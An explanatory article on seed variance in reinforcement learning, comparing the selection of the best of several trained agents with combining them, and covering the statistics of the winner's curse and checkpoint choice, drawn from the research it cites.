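# Picking the best of several trained reinforcement-learning agents or combining them: which is more robust to seed variance

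## What is seed variance, and how far apart do identical training runs end up?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A standard small example is the pendulum swing-up. A rod hangs from a motorised joint, and the motor is too weak to lift the rod in one push, so the program has to swing it back and forth until it stands upright and then balance it there. At each time step, the program receives three numbers describing the rod's angle and speed and outputs one number, the motor's torque. It earns reward for each step the rod is close to upright.

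The rod, the joint and the reward rule together form the *environment*. The *policy* is the trained rule that maps what the system observes to an action, usually a neural network, and the *agent* is the system that follows it. One attempt at the task, here 1,000 time steps, is an *episode*. The *return* is the total reward collected in one episode. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used collection of simulated control tasks, it lies between 0 and 1,000. Episodes start with the rod at different angles, so one agent's return varies from episode to episode, and its true performance is its expected return:

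$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$ and $T$ the length of the episode.

A *run* is one complete training of one agent from a given configuration, which sets the algorithm, network size, training length and so on. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of a run. Training again with only the seed changed usually produces a different agent. The difference may be slight, or, if the task is to balance a rod, one agent may succeed while the other never gets the rod upright. *Seed variance* is this spread in performance or behaviour across runs that differ only in their seed.

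There are two broad ways to respond to seed variance. *Selection* means training several agents, scoring them and deploying only the one that scores best. *Combination* means using what several trained agents have learned together, for instance by having them vote on every action. Either method can improve on a single agent only if the runs differ, because identical agents would perform equally well and vote the same way.

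### Where the randomness enters

A run of the pendulum task uses random numbers in at least four places. The network's initial weights are random. The agent explores by trying partly random actions to find out which earn reward. Each episode starts from a random position. The training algorithm computes its updates from minibatches, which are small random samples of the agent's experience. Hardware adds variation that the seed does not control, because graphics processors may sum long lists of numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then makes the totals differ in their last digits.

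Most of these sources also exist in supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. Two supervised runs with different seeds see the same examples in a different order. A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data, because its actions determine which situations it meets, so a few chance actions can change the data it collects and, in turn, how skilled it becomes. Suppose one pendulum agent happens to swing the rod upright early in training. It learns from the reward to repeat that swing more often, so its next batch of data contains more successes. An agent without that early luck collects thousands of steps without reward and has little to learn from.

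Some evidence supports this account. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 networks on each of three supervised tasks: recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs and locating objects in pictures. They measured spread as a percentage of the possible range of scores, and it was no more than 5% on any supervised task. For their reinforcement-learning agents on simulated control tasks, the average spread at the end of training was between about 10% and 33%, depending on the algorithm. This comparison isn't proof, because the two sets of tasks differ in many ways besides where the data come from.

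### Three kinds of robustness

The word "robust" has three meanings in this field, and a method can improve one kind of robustness while leaving the others alone.

- **Robustness across runs:** training again with a new seed gives an agent of similar quality. This is a property of the training procedure.
- **Robustness across episodes:** one finished agent performs evenly from one episode to the next.
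- **Robustness under changed conditions:** an agent keeps working when the environment departs from the one it trained in. The rod may be heavier or the motor worn, or a physical robot may take the place of the simulator, where agents with equal simulated scores need not stay equal.

A formula separates variation across runs from variation across episodes. Pick a run at random, then one episode of the resulting agent at random, and write $G$ for the return. The variance of $G$ has two parts:

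$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \operatorname{Var}_s\big(J(\pi_s)\big) + \mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid \pi_s)\big]$$

where $\pi_s$ is the policy that seed $s$ produces. The term $\operatorname{Var}_s(J(\pi_s))$ is the spread of true performance across runs. The other term is the variance across episodes of a single agent, averaged over agents. Changed conditions appear nowhere in the formula, which assumes one fixed environment.

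Two pendulum agents can both have an expected return of 900 even if one collects 900 in every episode and the other collects 1,000 in nine episodes out of ten and nothing in the tenth. Few people would want the second agent to control heavy machinery. Which kind of robustness matters most depends on the user. A firm that retrains a controller for every new machine needs robustness across runs, while a firm that trains once and deploys one agent can discard its bad runs and needs the remaining agent to behave well across episodes and under changed conditions.

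### A hundred runs on each of 59 control tasks

Concern about seeds dates from the early years of deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports ten runs of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. The runs differed only in their seeds, and all used HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged body has to run. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant in a t-test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, so the experiment shows that averages of five runs can mislead, but not how often they do.

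The spread depended heavily on the algorithm and task. Across five runs of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a successor of TRPO, the 95% confidence interval for mean return on HalfCheetah was 1,920 to 4,165. Across five runs of TRPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged body, it was only 2,854 to 3,076.

Henderson and colleagues also objected to papers that reported only the best few of a larger set of runs. Their objection applies to claims about algorithms, because publishing the best run's score misleads readers about what to expect from the next run. An engineer who needs one working agent can still deploy the best run, provided that its score is trustworthy.

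Tanaka and Mahmood have since measured the spread on a much larger scale. They trained 100 agents on each of 59 simulated control tasks with each of two standard algorithms, PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), for 11,800 runs in all. Forty-eight of the tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite and 11 from the MuJoCo set. PPO improves the policy in small steps from freshly collected data, which it then discards. SAC stores its experience, reuses it many times and trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the future return of taking an action in a situation. PPO runs lasted 10 million time steps and SAC runs 1 million.

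Their measure of spread is the distance between a near-worst and a near-best run, as a share of the range of possible scores:

$$\text{min-max IPR-90} = \frac{U^{(95)} - U^{(5)}}{M - m} \times 100\%$$

IPR stands for inter-percentile range. $U^{(95)}$ and $U^{(5)}$ are the 95th and 5th percentiles of performance among the runs, and $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest performance on the task. For the Control Suite, these limits are 1,000 and 0. The MuJoCo tasks have no known limits, so Tanaka and Mahmood used the extremes they observed across all their experiments. On walker-stand, in which a simulated pair of legs has to stay upright, PPO runs ranged from about 200 to about 900. If those were the 5th and 95th percentiles, the IPR would be 70%. The measure uses the central 90% of runs as a compromise, because a narrower band would miss the bad runs that matter for risk, and a single extreme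 result could distort the full range.

"Performance" here means the average return over all episodes of a run, including the early ones, so a slow learner scores low even if its final agent is excellent. Henderson and colleagues called this the online view and distinguished it from the evaluation of a finished policy. Anyone choosing among finished agents needs the latter, and the closest substitute in the data is the return over the last 100,000 steps. The average spread over those steps was larger than over the whole run for both PPO (33% against 29%) and SAC (25% against 20%), so longer training did not bring the runs closer together.

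Tanaka and Mahmood tested whether each distribution was Gaussian and found a significant departure in about 68% of cases. Many of these distributions were lopsided, with a long tail of poor runs, and some had two peaks. The clearest two-peaked case is PPO on the pendulum swing-up, where about 30% of the runs failed, with performance near zero, while the rest learned the task. The feedback described above is a likely reason, since an agent that never gets the rod upright never receives a reward.

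A mean and a standard deviation describe results badly when some runs fail and the rest succeed. Suppose 30% of runs score 0 and 70% score some value $v$. The mean is $0.7v$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7}\,v \approx 0.46v$, so a band of one standard deviation either side of the mean extends from $0.24v$ to $1.16v$. This band excludes every failed run, and its upper end is higher than any run's score. Most papers draw standard errors or confidence intervals instead, which are even less informative. They measure uncertainty about the mean, so they shrink towards zero as the number of runs grows, however widely the runs differ.

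Tanaka and Mahmood also ran TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the environment and plan with it, for 500,000 steps on the 48 Control Suite tasks. The table gives averages over tasks for the last 100,000 steps, as a percentage of the possible return.

| Algorithm | 5th percentile run | Median run | 95th percentile run | Min-max IPR-90 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
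| PPO | 21.1 | 30.5 | 39.2 | 33.4 | 13.3 |
| SAC | 25.9 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 25.3 | 8.5 |
| TD-MPC | 41.6 | 48.6 | 53.0 | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| TD-MPC2 | 38.7 | 50.2 | 54.0 | 17.5 | 7.2 |

The percentile columns cover all 48 tasks. The two spread columns cover only the 21 tasks on which all four algorithms had at least some success, because runs that all fail end up close together and would make an algorithm look consistent. On 17 of the 48 tasks, even a near-best TD-MPC run stayed below a return of 200. A narrow spread can mean that runs reliably succeed or that they reliably fail, and if they fail, choosing among more of them gains almost nothing.

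A better algorithm doesn't necessarily have a smaller spread either. Tanaka and Mahmood compared the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a classic algorithm for games, with Rainbow, a later improvement on it, using 100 runs on each of five Atari video games. Rainbow raised the median score in the final phase from 21% to 72% of the range, and its near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best runs. The spread fell only slightly, from 24% to 21%.

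Changes inside the network can reduce seed variance, at least for some algorithms. Tanaka and Mahmood added two forms of normalisation to both the policy and critic networks. LayerNorm rescales the signals within each layer to a common size, and the other scales the output of the last hidden layer to length one. They tracked the median as well as the spread, because the spread would also narrow if every run collapsed to the minimum. For PPO, normalisation either narrowed the spread with little loss in median performance or raised performance, and the two techniques worked best together. For SAC, the spread generally stayed the same or grew. They kept the default settings throughout, so better tuning might still help SAC. For PPO, part of the seed variance is a fault in the training that users can fix before picking or combining agents.

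Agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, without acting for themselves during training, provide another test of the argument about self-generated data. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports seed variances for four such algorithms on tasks that include maze navigation and moving cubes. Averaged over configurations, the variances are between 0.001 and 0.006 on a success rate from 0 to 1, or standard deviations of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. That is well below PPO's 13 but no better than TD-MPC's 3. Seed variance therefore remains even with fixed data, and a good algorithm that collects its own data can be just as consistent.

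### Smaller spreads in language models, with exceptions

The seed controls much less when a language model undergoes reinforcement learning, because the runs of an experiment normally share starting weights set by earlier training, whereas the pendulum agent starts from random weights. In *WinDOM* (2026), which studies small models that locate the right place to click on a screen, the seed determines only which 8,000 training prompts a run uses, their order, and the random sampling of answers. Three runs started from byte-identical weights and used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. They ended within 0.9 percentage points of each other on the project's own test, and within 0.6 and 0.4 points on two outside benchmarks.

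Other projects report similar figures. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent for machine-learning work three times from one checkpoint, rewarding only the final outcome. Its success rates were 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, a standard deviation of 1.0 point. On programming problems, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of about 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about images, three times from each of two differently prepared checkpoints. The standard deviation was 0.19 points from one checkpoint and 1.08 from the other, so the preparation before reinforcement learning may affect how much the seed matters.

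A standard deviation near one point is small compared with the 3 to 13 points in the control tasks. The obvious explanation is that the runs share starting weights, so every run begins with a model that already solves part of the task and sees some reward from the start. Benchmark scores also pool many questions, so differences on particular questions can cancel out. In *PRIOR*, for example, the checkpoint with an overall standard deviation of 1.08 points had one of 3.36 on a single benchmark of scientific charts. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the rates of particular kinds of failure had standard deviations of up to 3.3 points although the overall score hardly moved, so two models with equal scores may fail in different ways.

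A measure of behaviour can even change sign. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent during a group conversation. To test whether the model's written reasoning influenced its decision, they compared cutting the reasoning off halfway with replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. If the content matters, filler should change more decisions than the cut does. In the untrained model, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and the cut changed 27.7%, a gap of +0.126.

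Mendi and Bent then ran reinforcement learning three times with the same reward for correct decisions. The gaps were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant when tested across individual conversations, so a team with only one of these runs could have published a confident conclusion in either direction. A test over many conversations can establish how one trained model behaves but not what effect the reward has, because each run is only one observation of that effect.

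Headline scores can also vary widely between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook about training language models on one or a few graphics processors, reports a standard deviation between seeds of about 5 points. Spreads were larger still for an agent that operates a computer from screenshots. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) corrected single faults in a 35-billion-parameter model and counted how often the corrected agent took the right action at the moment of the fault. When trained to stop after completing an order, it did so 97% of the time, with a standard deviation of 6 points. When trained to click one specific button, it did so 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the time in five runs. An earlier draft had concluded from a failed attempt that this kind of training could not fix the fault.

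Sahu and Pandey looked for the source of the variation by pairing each of three fresh batches of training data with the same eight seeds. On the button task, the batch accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for only about 10%. Most of the rest was residual variance that neither factor explained. One configuration scored 5%, then 86% when retrained unchanged. Someone who repeats a whole project with new data should therefore expect more variation than someone who changes only the seed.

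These results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than they appear. The method for the button task combined reinforcement learning with imitation of a second model's corrections, and results for a different fault, which Sahu and Pandey treated with imitation alone, still had a standard deviation of 26 points. They attribute the spread to the original model almost never clicking in the right place, so training had to build the skill from almost nothing and sometimes failed. This resembles the pendulum case. But it cannot be the full explanation, because the original model was even less likely to stop after an order, and training corrected that fault reliably.

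### How little three runs reveal

Most of the language-model figures above come from three runs, which is too few to measure spread well. If results follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 1.0 point from three runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true value from 0.5 to 6.3 points. That range narrows to 0.6 to 2.9 with five runs, 0.7 to 1.8 with ten, and 0.9 to 1.2 with 100. Agreement among several separate projects is better evidence than any one of them. However, researchers often repeat their runs to show that their main result holds, and those whose results did not hold may be less likely to publish the figures.

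When results have two peaks, a small set of runs can miss the bad peak. If 30% of runs fail, as with PPO on the pendulum, the chance that three runs show no failure is $0.7^3$, or 34%. With five runs it is 17%, and with ten about 3%. Sahu and Pandey's ten runs on the button task fell into two clusters, around 80% and 9%. A test against a single peak gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive but not significant at the usual threshold. With only five runs it gave p = 0.38, and the second cluster would have been mistaken for bad luck.

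The number of runs that an experiment needs depends on its purpose. For comparing two training methods, Verma gives the standard formula

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of seeds for each method, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ the true difference to detect. The constants $z_\alpha = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$ correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. With Verma's $\sigma$ of 5 points, a gain of 5 points requires 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points 44 and a gain of 2 points 99. With a $\sigma$ of 1 point, four seeds would do for a gain of 2 points. A small spread therefore makes small experiments adequate, but it takes more than a small experiment to establish that the spread is small.

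When simulation takes little compute, the remedy is to run more seeds. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) checked how their confidence intervals changed with the number of seeds in *CRAX*, a fast simulator for agents that must respect safety limits. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and the team settled on ten.

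## How much does picking the best of several agents gain?

Robotics teams already use selection. For example, *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training several seeds and picking the one that did best in a stress test. The agent that wins such a comparison is the *champion*.

Selection gains most when the scoring is perfect, so that each agent's score equals its expected return. If true performance also follows a bell curve across runs, the champion's performance is on average

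$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \le N} J_i\right] = \mu + m_N\,\sigma_T$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, $J_i$ the true performance of agent $i$, $\mu$ the mean across runs and $\sigma_T$ the standard deviation across runs. The factor $m_N$ is the average value of the largest of $N$ independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

$$m_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

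In the integral, $\varphi(x)$ is the probability density of one draw at $x$, and $\Phi(x)^{N-1}$ is the probability that the other $N-1$ draws all lie below $x$. The factor $N$ appears because any of the draws could be the largest.

| Agents trained | $m_N$ | Gain per extra agent since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.08 |
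| 20 | 1.87 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.01 |

Picking the best of three agents gains more than half as much as picking the best of ten, and going from ten to twenty adds only a third of a standard deviation.

The gain from picking the best agent depends on how much the runs vary. In Tanaka and Mahmood's control tasks, the standard deviation near the end of training averaged 13.3 points of the possible return for PPO and 3.4 for TD-MPC. Picking the best of five would gain about 15 points over an average PPO run and about 4 over an average TD-MPC run. For a language model with a standard deviation of 1 point, it would gain just over 1 point.

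Selection is also limited to the agents that training produces. Averaged over those tasks, a near-best PPO run reached 39.2% of the possible return and a median TD-MPC run reached 48.6%, so changing the algorithm would have gained more than picking the best of twenty PPO runs.

The formula assumes a bell curve, but many of the measured distributions have a long tail of poor runs. This tail raises the standard deviation without making the good runs any better, so the formula tends to overstate the gain.

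### When some runs fail outright

The case for picking the best agent is stronger when runs either succeed or fail, as with PPO on the pendulum, where about 30% of runs failed. If runs fail independently, the chance that all $N$ fail is $0.3^N$, which is 2.7% for three runs and 0.24% for five. If failed runs score 0 and the others score $v$, a single run averages $0.7v$ and the best of three averages $0.97v$.

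Measured in standard deviations, this gain is smaller than it would be for a bell curve (0.60 instead of 0.85 for three runs), because no run can exceed $v$. But a single run has a 30% chance of producing a useless agent, and picking the best of three nearly removes that risk. A few scoring episodes are enough to tell whether an agent keeps the rod upright or leaves it hanging.

Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, turn the calculation round and ask how many copies a user needs. If each copy fails with probability $\gamma$ and the user accepts a probability $\delta$ that all of them fail, the number is

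$$M = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log \gamma} \right\rceil$$

With $\gamma = 0.3$, four copies bring the risk below 1% and six bring it below 0.1%. Afshar and Pacchiano use the formula for a method that trains all the copies side by side. In each round, a selector lets one copy act for an episode and learn from it, and it gives more episodes to copies that have earned more reward. However, the method's guaranteed limit on the reward lost during training loosens as the number of copies, $M$, grows.

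Both calculations assume that runs fail independently. In Sahu and Pandey's experiments on a computer-using agent, the batch of training data accounted for far more of the variance than the seed did. If a bad batch causes the failures and every run uses the same batch, all five runs will fail as often as a single run would. A team would then have to vary the data as well as the seed.

### What noisy scores take away

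Nobody knows an agent's expected return exactly. A team estimates it by averaging the returns of some test episodes, and luck in those episodes adds an error. Write the score of agent $i$ as $X_i = J_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_\varepsilon$. The *reliability* of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from true differences:

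$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

The observed scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$, so the top score lies on average $m_N\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$ above the mean. Only part of that lead is real. If true performance and errors both follow bell curves, an agent whose score is $d$ points above the mean is on average $\lambda d$ points better than the mean. The champion's true lead and the amount by which its score overstates it are therefore

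$$\text{true lead} = \lambda\, m_N\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2} = m_N\,\sigma_T\sqrt{\lambda}$$

$$\text{overstatement} = (1-\lambda)\, m_N\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2} = m_N\,\sigma_\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\lambda}$$

This overstatement is called the *winner's curse*. The top-scoring candidate tends to look better than it is because luck in the scoring helped it win. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a study of how groups of fallible judges make choices, gives the same expression for picking the best of $N$ machine-learning models.

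Suppose a team trains ten agents whose true performance has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the scoring noise has the same standard deviation. Half of the variance in scores then comes from real differences between agents, so $\lambda = 0.5$. On average, the top-scoring agent scores $1.54 \times 14.1 = 21.8$ points above the mean, but its true performance is only 10.9 points above the mean, which is still much better than picking an agent at random. With perfect scoring, the true lead would have been 15.4 points, so noise lowers the chosen agent's true performance by 4.5 points and makes its score overstate that performance by 10.9 points.

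More test episodes help in both respects, because the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. If the return varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 30 points, nine episodes per agent give the noise of 10 points in the example.

| Episodes per agent | Scoring noise | Reliability | Champion's score above mean | Champion's true lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
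| 9 | 10 | 0.50 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.80 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| 144 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 15.9 | 14.9 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 0 |

As testing becomes more accurate, the winning agent's score falls while its true performance rises, so a team that compares only winning scores could conclude that better testing had made its agents worse. Training more agents is a poor substitute for testing them properly. Picking the best of twenty agents tested for nine episodes each gives a true lead of 13.2 points, slightly less than picking the best of ten tested for 36 episodes each, and the overstatement in the winner's score grows to 13.2 points.

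Re-testing the chosen agent on new episodes corrects the overstatement. Its new score averages 10.9 above the mean, which is the true gain. The re-test does not improve the choice, because the team has already made it.

Re-testing several finalists can improve the choice. Suppose the team tests ten agents for nine episodes each, gives the top three another 27 each, and chooses the champion on all 36. The champion's true lead then rises to about 13 points. This takes 171 episodes, against 360 for testing all ten agents 36 times. Choosing among the finalists again slightly inflates the winner's score (the winner's curse), so an unbiased final estimate requires testing the champion on new episodes.

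If each episode ends in either success or failure, an agent that succeeds with probability $p$ has a measured success rate over $n$ episodes with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. *WATERFALL* (2026), a system for designing reward functions, uses 1,000 episodes per seed where the simulator is fast enough, which keeps the standard error to 1.6 percentage points or less. If ten agents all had a true success rate of 50%, the highest measured rate would on average be about 2.4 points too high after 1,000 episodes each, and about 17 points too high after 20 episodes each, which may be all that a physical robot allows. *WATERFALL* uses its scores to pick the median seed, because it needs an example of what a reward function typically produces.

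### Does the formula match real choices?

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a closely related model on language models that improve their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instruction, scored them on a small set of test items and kept the best if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang also scored the candidates on 600 separate items to see how much of the winner's measured lead was real. With 16 test items, 1% to 51% of the lead was real, depending on the setting. The bell-curve model predicted this share with an average error of 6.4 percentage points across nine settings and test sets of 8 to 256 items.

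The model did worst where a few candidates were disastrous. Such candidates increase the true variance and therefore the calculated reliability, but this is little evidence that the scores can separate the good candidates. Reinforcement-learning runs with a long tail of failures are likely to cause the same problem. A team can reduce it by discarding the obvious failures before calculating reliability.

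The winner's curse grows when a team keeps choosing on the same test items. The measured gain from the first change that a loop accepted in its first round was too high by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. By the end of the loops, the reported scores exceeded accuracy on the separate items by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the first and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but with so few items, individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

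These experiments chose among instructions, so the percentages do not carry over to trained agents. But the same mechanism applies whenever a team picks the highest of several uncertain scores, including when it picks among agents.

Some of the luck in testing may not affect which agent is picked. If every agent starts from the same easy positions, all their scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. Hu and Tang therefore model this shared error separately. Testing all agents from identical starting positions makes their scores easier to compare, though the scores may still overestimate or underestimate future performance.

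### Why erratic agents win too often

The formulas above use the same scoring noise for every agent. Real agents differ in how much their returns vary from episode to episode, and selection then favours those with more variable returns. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) examined this in five Atari games. They trained ten seeds of each of three algorithms on each game, then had every trained agent play its game 100 times.

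Some agents' scores spread over a very wide range. On Breakout, where the player knocks down a wall of bricks with a ball, scores covered nearly everything possible in the first level, although the reported mean and standard error were 209.3 ± 3.2. On Q*bert, agents trained with the A2C algorithm had a mean of about 2,425, which was one of the scores they reached least often because their results fell into two clusters. For one combination of algorithm and game, all ten seeds had similar score distributions. Testing each seed on only a few games could have made those agents look different, and the choice of the "best" one would then have depended on luck.

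Some researchers choose the agent with the highest single score. Clary and colleagues warn that this favours agents with high variance over agents with high expected returns. If a team compares the best episodes of the two pendulum agents, which both have an expected return of 900, it will almost always choose the one that sometimes gets a return of zero.

Comparing means reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose a team has one steady agent that always collects 900 and nine erratic agents that each collect 1,000 with probability 0.85 and otherwise nothing, for an expected return of 850. If the team runs five episodes per agent, each erratic agent has a 44% chance of a perfect record, which gives it a higher mean than the steady agent. The chance that at least one of the nine has a perfect record is 99.5%, so the team will almost certainly pass over its best agent. With 400 episodes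 per agent, the chance of this mistake drops below 2%.

Clary and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of an agent's scores, which takes far less computation than training more seeds. To correct the choice itself, they suggest scoring the winner again, checking the choice across separate parts of the scores, or adjusting statistically for the number of candidates. Their experiments used algorithms from around 2019, but the argument about variance does not depend on the algorithm.

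### Choosing among checkpoints of one run

Selection also takes place within a single run. Performance can rise and fall during training, so the last policy may be worse than an earlier one. A saved copy of the policy from some point in training is a *checkpoint*, and a team has to decide which one represents the run. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared three common rules using PPO on seven control tasks, with 30 seeds per task:

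- **Last:** keep the final policy.
- **Train:** keep the policy with the best average return over the most recent training episodes, 50 in the main comparison.
- **Validation:** pause training at intervals, run the current policy on separate test episodes and keep the best scorer.

To find out which policies were best, the team ran each one from 500 starting positions that the validation rule had not used. They divided the last policy's drop from the peak by the gap between the peak and the average up to that point. If the last policy was worse than the average, they divided by the gap between the peak and the last policy instead, so the result never exceeded 1. The median ranged from 0.02 on a lunar-landing task to 0.44 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, where the last policy had typically lost almost half of the peak's lead over the average.

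The second measure compares the policy that a rule picked with the best one available:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{J(\text{picked}) - J(\text{worst})}{J(\text{best}) - J(\text{worst})}$$

Validation takes time that the run could have spent on more training, so the comparison for the validation rule includes the policies that the extra training could have reached. Echevarrieta and colleagues divided each run into early, middle and late stages, which gave 21 combinations of task and stage. The validation rule's median accuracy was at least 0.75 in all 21. The other two rules reached that level in 20, so they usually did acceptably and the typical loss was moderate.

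Validation had a clearer advantage when performance had dropped. Leaving out ties, it picked a better policy than the final one in 66% of cases with a small drop (a share below 0.25), 95% with a medium drop and 100% with a large one (above 0.75). Against the train rule, the figures were 75%, 88% and 92%. The train rule is handicapped because its recent episodes come from a mixture of policies and include the agent's random exploratory actions, and because PPO has already used the same data to update the policy. Its estimates often keep rising smoothly while true performance falls.

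Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend validating with five episodes from fixed starting positions, as often as possible without using more than 20% of the resources that learning uses. They chose these settings, and the 50 episodes for the train rule, by their accuracy on the same runs they then used to compare the rules. They tried more settings for validation than for the train rule, so a winner's curse may make validation look slightly better than it is. This bias is unlikely to explain validation's large margin after big drops.

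Five episodes are enough here partly because the candidates differ so much. Echevarrieta and colleagues compared rankings from small sets of starting positions with the ranking from 500. The average rank correlation was between 0.84 and 0.98 for five positions, depending on the task, and at least 0.97 on every task for 100 positions. But these rankings include both nearly untrained and finished policies, which are easy to tell apart. Ten finished agents of similar quality differ less in true performance, so scores from the same five episodes would be less reliable.

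A team that picks the best checkpoint of each run and then the best run is choosing from far more candidates than it has seeds. Ten runs with 50 checkpoints each make 500 candidates. If all were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the top score would be too high by about three standard deviations of the evaluation noise. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, but the validation score used to select an agent should not also serve as the estimate of its performance.

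How a team represents each run can also affect which run it selects. In a preliminary experiment, Echevarrieta and colleagues applied successive halving to the 30 seeds of each task, dropping the worse half of the runs at each stage until one remained. The procedure spent more of its budget on poor policies with the last or train rule than with validation. On Walker2d, the median accuracy of the resulting choice was below 0.75 with those two rules and close to 1 with validation.

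### Is the selected agent at least as good as every other?

In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) claim that selecting the best policy from a set of trained agents guarantees that it will "perform at least as well as any single policy in the set". DCVerse, a platform for controlling data-centre cooling, trains many agents with different algorithms, settings and seeds inside a *digital twin*, a simulation that engineers calibrate against measurements from the real building. The paper bases the guarantee on its definition of $J_{\max}$ as the highest expected return in the set, which means that $J_{\max} \ge J(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$ in the set.

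The inequality is true by definition, since the largest number in a list is at least as large as the others. The conclusion also requires the selected policy to have the largest true return, but a team can only select the one with the largest *estimated* return. In the example with ten agents and nine episodes each, the selected agent falls on average 4.5 points short of the best agent in the set. The inequality does not apply to voting or policy averaging, which the paper lists among the ways to use the set, because a combined policy may perform differently from all of its members.

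A weaker guarantee does hold. If no agent's score is wrong by more than $e$ points, then

$$J(\text{champion}) \ge J_{\max} - 2e$$

At worst, the champion's score is $e$ too high and the best agent's score is $e$ too low. The original claim is the special case $e = 0$.

More episodes reduce only the part of $e$ that comes from luck. Arbuzov separates such noise from bias that recurs every time the same judge scores the same candidate. A simulator can have this kind of bias if it incorrectly models the effects of actions that one agent often takes. Suppose the true spread among agents is 10 points and the simulator's persistent errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. Reliability then cannot exceed 0.8, however many episodes the team runs. The best of ten agents will appear about 3.4 points better than it is, and re-testing it in the same simulator will repeat the error.

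Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large such errors can become. They built an artificial version of the problem of assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. In their version, no assignment could do better than chance. A standard method chose assignments using a predictive model learned from past data, and also used a model to estimate the benefit. The estimated gain was around 60%. Their mathematical examples show that training separate models on separate data, one for choosing and one for evaluating, need not solve the problem. Both models can have the same systematic errors, and the choice favours decisions that those errors make look good.

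DCVerse is less exposed to this problem because its twin is based on the physics of heat and on equipment specifications. The twin's average errors on six measured quantities were between 0.5% and 2.9%, including 1.86% for the cooling plant's total power. However, Zhang and colleagues used the twin to train the agents, choose among them and measure their savings. The best strategy used 4.09% less energy than conventional rules, and the runner-up, which controlled fewer devices, used 3.08% less. An error that affects all strategies equally would largely cancel out of these comparisons, but one that favours a single strategy would not, and the top two strategies are only about one percentage point apart. Zhang and colleagues say the framework still needs wider testing in real data centres.

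## Does picking the best agent hide the situations in which it fails?

An agent can have a high average return and still always fail in certain situations. Such a set of situations is a *fragile region*. For example, a pendulum agent might balance the rod from almost every starting angle but never from a few particular ones. One objection to picking the top-scoring agent is that it has fragile regions too, and that selection only hides them.

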